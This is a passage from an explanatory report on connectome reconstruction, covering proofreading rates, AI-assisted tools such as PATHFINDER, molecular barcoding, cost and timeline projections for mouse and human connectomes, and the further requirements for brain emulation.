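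Even within MICrONS, "proofread" can refer to different degrees of completeness. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the automatic segmentation left most dendrites nearly complete, though often with false merges, while axons needed both cleaning and extending. The researchers fully extended the axons of 84 neurons, but for another 64 they followed only the branches that ran from higher visual areas back to the primary visual cortex. Counting all 148 as finished would underestimate the time a complete axon takes.

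### Automating the corrections

Some newer tools automate part of proofreading. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a model on past human corrections to the male fly connectome. They estimate that it could provide 90% of the benefit of one merging procedure for 20% of the effort, and they accepted about 200,000 of its merges automatically. *Probe-EM*, which needs no task-specific training, cut manual proofreading time by 33.4% in its own test.

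Li and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models could make the same decisions as proofreaders. They showed each model a few views of a spot where a proofreader had made one, and asked either whether two coloured pieces belonged to one neuron or whether one piece wrongly joined two neurons. Guessing would score 50%. Without extra training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 57% and 73%, and at best 76% after seeing four examples. Their developers have since released stronger models.

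A much smaller open model, Gemma 4 12B, did far better after Li and colleagues trained it on about 530,000 expert decisions from Brown and colleagues' dataset. It scored 95% on splits and 91% on merges, about the same as a specialised network. When they trained it on a small set of decisions from mouse and fly data only, it scored 77% on merges in human tissue, compared with 67% for the best specialised network. These scores are high enough to help a proofreader but not to replace one. If software made all three million of FlyWire's edits with a 5% error rate, 150,000 would be wrong. The test also gives the model the location to check, while a proofreader has to find the error first.

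The largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, a system that researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus presented in 2025. It starts from a flood-filling segmentation that has cut neurons into too many pieces, then proposes many ways to join them. A second network judges whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. According to *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026), this network receives 8,192 points sampled from the surface of a fragment, within a sphere of 10 µm radius, and its training data include plausible fragments from proofread axons and implausible ones made by joining two unrelated axons. PATHFINDER then searches for the combination of pieces that gives the most plausible shapes overall. A segmentation network processes only a small block at a time, so it can easily miss that an axon has a second trunk, which is obvious at the scale of tens of micrometres.

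The team imaged a volume of mouse cortex with a multi-beam microscope and broad ion-beam milling, then tested PATHFINDER on it. People had proofread every axon in the volume, so the team could count PATHFINDER's remaining errors directly. They report about a tenth as many axon errors as the previous best method. They also estimate that a person could proofread about 67,200 µm³ an hour, up to 84 times the earlier rate, which implies a baseline of 800 µm³ an hour.

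At the density of neurons in MICrONS, the baseline works out to about 10 hours per neuron and the new rate to about seven minutes. The baseline is well below the 40 hours for a pyramidal axon, which is a different measure, so dividing 40 hours by 84 would not give the new rate. The new rate is an estimate from one unusually clean dataset, and the gain would probably be smaller for thin sections with gaps and folds.

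One multi-beam microscope recording 4 × 4 × 40 nm voxels around the clock covers 230,000 to 460,000 µm³ an hour at its effective rate. Keeping up with it would take about 1,300 to 2,500 full-time proofreaders, each covering 800 µm³ an hour and working 2,000 hours a year. At PATHFINDER's estimated rate, it would take 15 to 30. If that estimate holds up, the number of microscopes will start to matter about as much as the number of proofreaders.

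No independent group appears to have replicated the 84-fold gain. The main follow-up so far is MoGen, from some of the same researchers. Rieger and colleagues generated 126 million artificial neuron fragments to replace 10% of the implausible examples in the training data. Errors on the same mouse cortex fell 4.4%, from 0.795 to 0.760 per millimetre of axon, and replacing a larger share of the examples worked less well. If errors were independent, about 47% of 1 mm stretches of axon would now be error-free, up from 45%. Most long axons still contain at least one error. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) still describe human checking as the most time-consuming step.

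### Barcodes as another way to identify a neuron

Giving every neuron its own molecular label would make perfect tracing unnecessary, because software could match pieces of an axon across a gap, even if a whole section were missing. Earlier versions of this approach gave neurons random mixtures of fluorescent proteins, but these produced at most a few hundred distinguishable colours. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing PRISM, a method that uses protein barcodes instead. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. The proteins fill the cell, and researchers read the combination by staining expanded tissue with antibodies in several rounds.

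E11 Bio (2025) estimates that PRISM produces more than 750 times as many distinct barcodes as earlier multicolour methods, and the company has tried PRISM in part of a mouse hippocampus. This estimate is based on the number of labels, so it isn't comparable with PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain, which is based on hours of work saved.

Barcodes can help distinguish neurons even if many neurons share the same one. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a code of 25 proteins, each either present or absent, which allows about 34 million (2²⁵) combinations. In a human brain, each combination would occur in more than 2,000 neurons. But a neuron connects to only a few thousand others, so the chance that any of them shares its barcode is about 1 in 10,000. Roughly 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, and their positions would help to tell many of them apart.

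Getting the barcodes into the neurons is the harder problem. The virus has to reach every neuron, the protein combinations have to be spread evenly among them, and the proteins have to travel to the far ends of each axon. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leading virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. If it reached 20% of neurons at random, only 4% of connections would have a barcode in both neurons. Direct injections into many parts of the brain might do better, but nobody has yet labelled nearly all the neurons in a mammalian brain. E11 Bio (2024) intends to use PRISM on whole mouse brains and eventually human ones, which will first require solving this delivery problem.

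### Why there is no reliable trend line

Zanichelli and colleagues warn that nobody can yet draw a precise historical trend for reconstruction efficiency, because published methods differ in how much computing they used, how good the images were and what they set out to reconstruct. With the proofreading figures above, the trend depends heavily on which are compared. The 2018 figure of 11 hours per neuron is for tracing fly neurons by hand, while PATHFINDER's seven minutes in 2025 is an estimate for correcting mouse neurons. Comparing the two gives a nearly 100-fold improvement, with efficiency doubling about once a year. Comparing H01's 3.5 hours with MICrONS's 40 would suggest that proofreading had become 11 times slower.

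One proposal is that groups report errors, hours of human labour and computing operations, each per cubic micrometre of tissue. PATHFINDER's proofreading rate is already in this form, at about 0.000015 hours per µm³. Converting MoGen's rate of 0.76 errors per millimetre of axon requires the length of wiring in a given volume, which Rieger and colleagues put at several kilometres per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. If the length is four kilometres, MoGen's rate comes to about three million errors per cubic millimetre, or 0.003 per µm³.

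Comparing rates in hours per cubic micrometre would still require an agreed standard of completeness, because even finished maps leave many small twigs unattached. A group that left more of them unattached could report a faster rate without improving its methods.

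## Projecting to a whole mouse brain, a human brain and an emulation

A mouse connectome looks feasible in the 2030s if someone pays for it and the newest proofreading software performs as well on a whole brain as it did in its first test. Extending past growth gives later dates, from about 2040 to 2065. For a human brain, the same method gives dates from the late 2050s to about 2110. To turn either map into an emulation, researchers would also have to work out how its neurons and synapses behave.

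### Extending the neuron count

The largest finished map, of the male fly, has 166,691 proofread neurons. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many. Starting from the fly map, it takes 8.7 doublings to reach a mouse brain and 19 to reach a human brain. Multiplying each by the doubling time and counting from 2026 gives the dates below.

| Doubling time | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 2040 | 2057 |
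| 2 years | 2043 | 2064 |
| 4.5 years | 2065 | 2111 |

The 1.6-year row is based only on the jump from the hemibrain to FlyWire, so it deserves little weight. A fairer range for the doubling time is two to four and a half years, which leaves the mouse date uncertain by 22 years and the human date by 47.

Even that range is probably too optimistic, because it is calculated as if a mouse neuron took no more work to reconstruct than a fly neuron. A fly brain has about 290 cubic micrometres (µm³) of tissue per neuron and a mouse brain about 7,100, or 25 times as much. If groups also had to improve by that factor, at the same pace, it would add 9 to 21 years.

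Extrapolating from the volume record avoids this problem, but the record has not grown since the release of H01 in 2021. At its long-run doubling time of 2.4 years, counted from that release, it would reach a mouse brain in 2042 and a human brain in 2069. Counting from 2026 instead makes both dates five years later.

### Adding up the work

A second approach is to estimate the microscope time and labour the job would take, without extrapolating from past growth. At 10 nm, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. A multi-beam microscope with an effective rate of 200 million voxels a second would need about 79 years to record them, so twenty microscopes would need about four. A human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years. At 100 million voxels a second, the lower end of the effective range, these times double.

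Zanichelli and colleagues give the twenty-microscope figure, but elsewhere they write that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. The two estimates are compatible if the second assumes the lower imaging rate and voxels of 4 × 4 × 40 nm, which would give about 250 microscope-years.

Twenty multi-beam microscopes would cost up to $200 million. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 such microscopes, or up to $190 billion before maintenance, which costs about as much again every three to five years. Expansion microscopy might be far cheaper. LICONN, at the speed of its first demonstration, would need about 890,000 microscope-years for a human brain. The fast light-sheet microscope that scans whole expanded mouse brains records voxels 56 times faster and costs at most $250,000. Nobody has yet shown that it can work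 at LICONN's resolution, but if it could, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, and enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost about $4 billion.

The total proofreading time depends almost entirely on whether the rate reported for PATHFINDER holds up. At that rate, 67,200 µm³ an hour, and 2,000 working hours a year, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years, or a little over 900 people working for four years. At the earlier rate of 800 µm³ an hour, it would take about 310,000 person-years.

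Proofreading a human brain would take about 9 million person-years even at PATHFINDER's rate. This would cost about $180 billion at $10 an hour, which Zanichelli and colleagues give as the pay of outsourced proofreaders. So a mouse connectome mainly requires existing methods to work at scale, while a human one requires imaging and proofreading to become much cheaper still.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

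The most widely used estimate comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 study by the British research charity Wellcome. It found that proofreading a mouse brain by hand might take about 100,000 person-years, and it recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, or by 2033 to 2038.

Wellcome's total of 100,000 person-years works out to just under three hours per neuron. The average can be this far below the 40 hours that one expert gave for the local axon of a pyramidal cell in mouse cortex because only about 8.6 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cortex. About 52 million are in the cerebellum, and most of those are very small. Wellcome's total implies a proofreading rate of about 2,500 µm³ an hour, three times the baseline that PATHFINDER's developers used. Against that rate, PATHFINDER's gain is 27-fold rather than 84-fold.

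Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapted the Wellcome estimate for E11 Bio, the developer of the PRISM barcoding method, and put it in dollars:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million over five years |
| Alignment and segmentation | $400 million a year for two years |
| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion |

Payne also puts proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years. That would total $14 billion to $30 billion, so the annual and total figures can't both be right. The roadmap's statement that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost is true only at the top of the range in the table, since the share at $7 billion is 86%.

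Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading would cost "upwards of $1 billion", apparently drawing on the same Wellcome study. Most of the gap between the Wellcome and Payne estimates comes from differences in pay. The Wellcome total is 200 million hours of work, which costs $2 billion at $10 an hour. Payne's range implies $35 to $105 an hour, which is plausible for trained staff in a rich country once overheads are included. Hours of work are therefore a better starting point for comparing cost estimates.

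At PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading time falls to about 7.4 million hours, which would cost between $74 million and $780 million, depending on pay. Adding Payne's figures for the other stages would bring the total for a mouse connectome to roughly $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion. This total excludes any work still needed to stain and cut a whole mouse brain reliably.

### Extending the cost per neuron

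Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron, from sample preparation to proofreading, cost about $16,500 for the first worm map and roughly $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects, both in 2025 dollars. By these estimates, the cost per neuron fell 165-fold over 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average.

The chart of this trend in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* marks budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The trend would reach the mouse budget, about $14 a neuron, around 2040 and the human budget, about $1.20 a neuron, around 2059.

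Both dates depend on the $100 figure, which Zanichelli and colleagues gave while proofreading of the zebrafish was still under way. If the final cost is $200, the halving time would lengthen to 6.1 years, and the dates would move to about 2048 and 2070.

Cost per neuron is also not directly comparable across species, because a larval zebrafish has about 800 µm³ of brain per neuron, compared with 7,100 µm³ in a mouse and 14,000 µm³ in a human. More tissue per neuron means more imaging, and its longer, more branched axons give software more chances to make mistakes. Measuring cost per cubic micrometre accounts for the extra imaging but not the extra mistakes. The worm cost about $100 per cubic micrometre and the zebrafish about 12 cents, a halving every four years. Mapping a mouse brain for $1 billion would require a cost of 0.2 cents, which this trend reaches around 2049. A human brain for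 $100 billion would follow around 2068. The worm's volume is a rough estimate, but this calculation suggests that projections based on cost per neuron are about a decade too early.

The chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* instead shows the cost approaching $1 a neuron by 2030. Falling from $100 to $1 in five years would mean halving every nine months, seven times faster than the trend. Even free proofreading wouldn't achieve this for a mouse, because on Payne's figures imaging, alignment and segmentation alone cost $1.1 billion, or $16 a neuron.

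To reach $1 a neuron, the other stages would also have to become about 16 times cheaper. Payne expects this to happen, with light-sheet microscopes imaging expanded tissue at a tenth of the cost and newer networks making segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. Together, these changes would bring imaging and segmentation down to between 50 cents and $1.60 a neuron.

This case for a break from the trend is coherent, but it requires three separate improvements to work at once on whole brains, and it comes from an organisation developing one of the methods. Payne predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be possible within five years, with the imaged volume growing about tenfold a year. Starting from PRISM's pilot of about 0.01 mm³, tenfold annual growth would reach a whole mouse brain in 4.7 years, so the prediction is at least consistent with the plan. Staying on that schedule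 would require imaging about a cubic millimetre by the end of 2026.

A break caused by proofreading has better support, because PATHFINDER's developers have measured its errors on real mouse cortex. Independent replication on a second dataset, especially one with missing sections, would do more to justify an early date for a whole mouse brain than another point on the cost chart.

### Why a wiring diagram is not yet a working model

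To run a connectome as a model, researchers also need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how quickly its effect fades, and how each neuron combines its inputs. Kording and colleagues argue that researchers cannot infer these values from wiring alone, and often can't from recordings of activity either, because many combinations of these values produce the same activity. For example, a neuron with strong excitation and strong inhibition can fire at the same rate as one where both are weak, but the two will respond very differently to a drug that blocks inhibition.

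The worm is the usual evidence for this view, because its wiring has been public for 40 years and nobody has produced a faithful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in a virtual body and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical. The model does not learn, and its developers had to tune the synapses until its activity matched recordings.

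Another group stimulated single neurons in living worms and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that act on distant cells without a synapse.

However, the worm may make the problem look worse than it is. Many of its neurons use graded voltages where mammalian neurons fire spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. Researchers also lacked the tools to stimulate chosen neurons with light until 2005, and no large dataset yet records 90% of the worm's neurons at once. The failure to emulate it therefore reflects missing measurements as well as the limits of what a wiring diagram can show.

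Philip Shiu and colleagues, however, built a model of the fruit fly brain from the FlyWire map, predictions of which transmitter each neuron uses, and one adjustable number that set the strength of every synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly on feeding and grooming. This is some evidence that wiring can predict much of the activity in circuits that carry a signal from a sense organ to a muscle. But the model's neurons were silent until stimulated, and it left out gap junctions and most slower chemical signalling, so it provides little evidence about a brain's ongoing activity or how it learns.

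Kording and colleagues propose learning the missing rules from examples. Researchers would stimulate neurons and synapses, record the responses, and then image the same tissue with labels for its receptors and other proteins. A model trained on many pairs of recordings and images would estimate a synapse's behaviour from its image alone, with a range of uncertainty. Because the model would learn about components rather than whole circuits, it would not need recordings from every brain it was applied to.

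There is some evidence that this can work, since one study of mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Kording and colleagues propose testing it first on the retina, because its inputs and outputs are well understood, and also on the worm. They estimate that training would need paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse, and those measurements don't yet exist.

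Zanichelli and colleagues favour learning the rules in worms, flies and larval zebrafish, then applying them to mammals, because microscopes can record individual neurons only in the outer 1 to 1.5 mm of a mouse brain and most of it will remain out of reach. The main uncertainty, which Kording and colleagues acknowledge, is whether the rules transfer between species, such as from fish to mouse. They also acknowledge that small errors could compound across a large circuit and that fixed tissue may not preserve everything that matters.

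If the rules don't transfer, researchers would have to collect the paired data again in mammals. A mouse connectome would still help them decide what to measure. In the fly, only about 0.01% of possible pairs of neurons form a synapse, so knowing the wiring could reduce the number of direct interactions to test by a factor of about 10,000.

### Computing power

Computing power is a smaller obstacle to emulating a mouse brain than a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a mouse brain would take about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics processor is fast enough, but it has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the data would take four to seven of them.

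The speed figure appears to leave out synapses. It comes from 0.3 to 4 million operations a second per neuron, which is about what the equations for the neuron alone require. At the synapse density in MICrONS, a mouse brain would have roughly 280 billion synapses. Updating each one every 0.1 milliseconds, with about eight operations per update, would take about 22 petaFLOP/s, or about 200 times the published figure. A few hundred processors could still handle this, and software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives would need far less computation.

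A human brain is much harder to simulate. The largest simulation so far had 86 billion simplified neurons, with connections inferred from brain scans. It used about 14,000 processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At this scale, memory and the links between processors limit speed more than arithmetic does.

The requirements could also rise well beyond these figures if emulation needs more biological detail. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second for the human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates leave out long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built to match them could not form lasting memories.

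### Emulation and advanced AI

Some people who work on AI safety hope that emulations of trusted humans could help society manage the arrival of AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Human emulation would have to arrive before such AI or very soon after it, which looks unlikely. If such AI arrives within 20 years, it will come before even the earliest date projected from the trends for a human connectome, which is only part of an emulation.

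The AI itself could then speed up the remaining work. It could take over segmentation, proofreading and much of the modelling, but some steps would still take time:

- Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how synapses change.
- Fixing, staining and expanding a brain takes several weeks.
- Scanning destroys the brain, so a careful team would first scan and emulate at least one mouse, to check that it was collecting the right information.
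- Scanning a human brain within a year would take about 16,000 fast light-sheet microscopes, and someone would have to build them.

If every step worked the first time, the whole sequence might take about six months and $10 billion of equipment. It would more likely take a year or more, because a mistake in the learning rules might show up only after an emulation had run for a long time.

This estimate assumes that advanced AI does not find a fundamentally faster way to scan a brain and that spending on emulation stays modest until then. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation today, so spending on a scale similar to the AI industry's could bring human emulation forward considerably.

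Emulations of small animals' brains could come much sooner. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and small fish, could be emulated within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars each.
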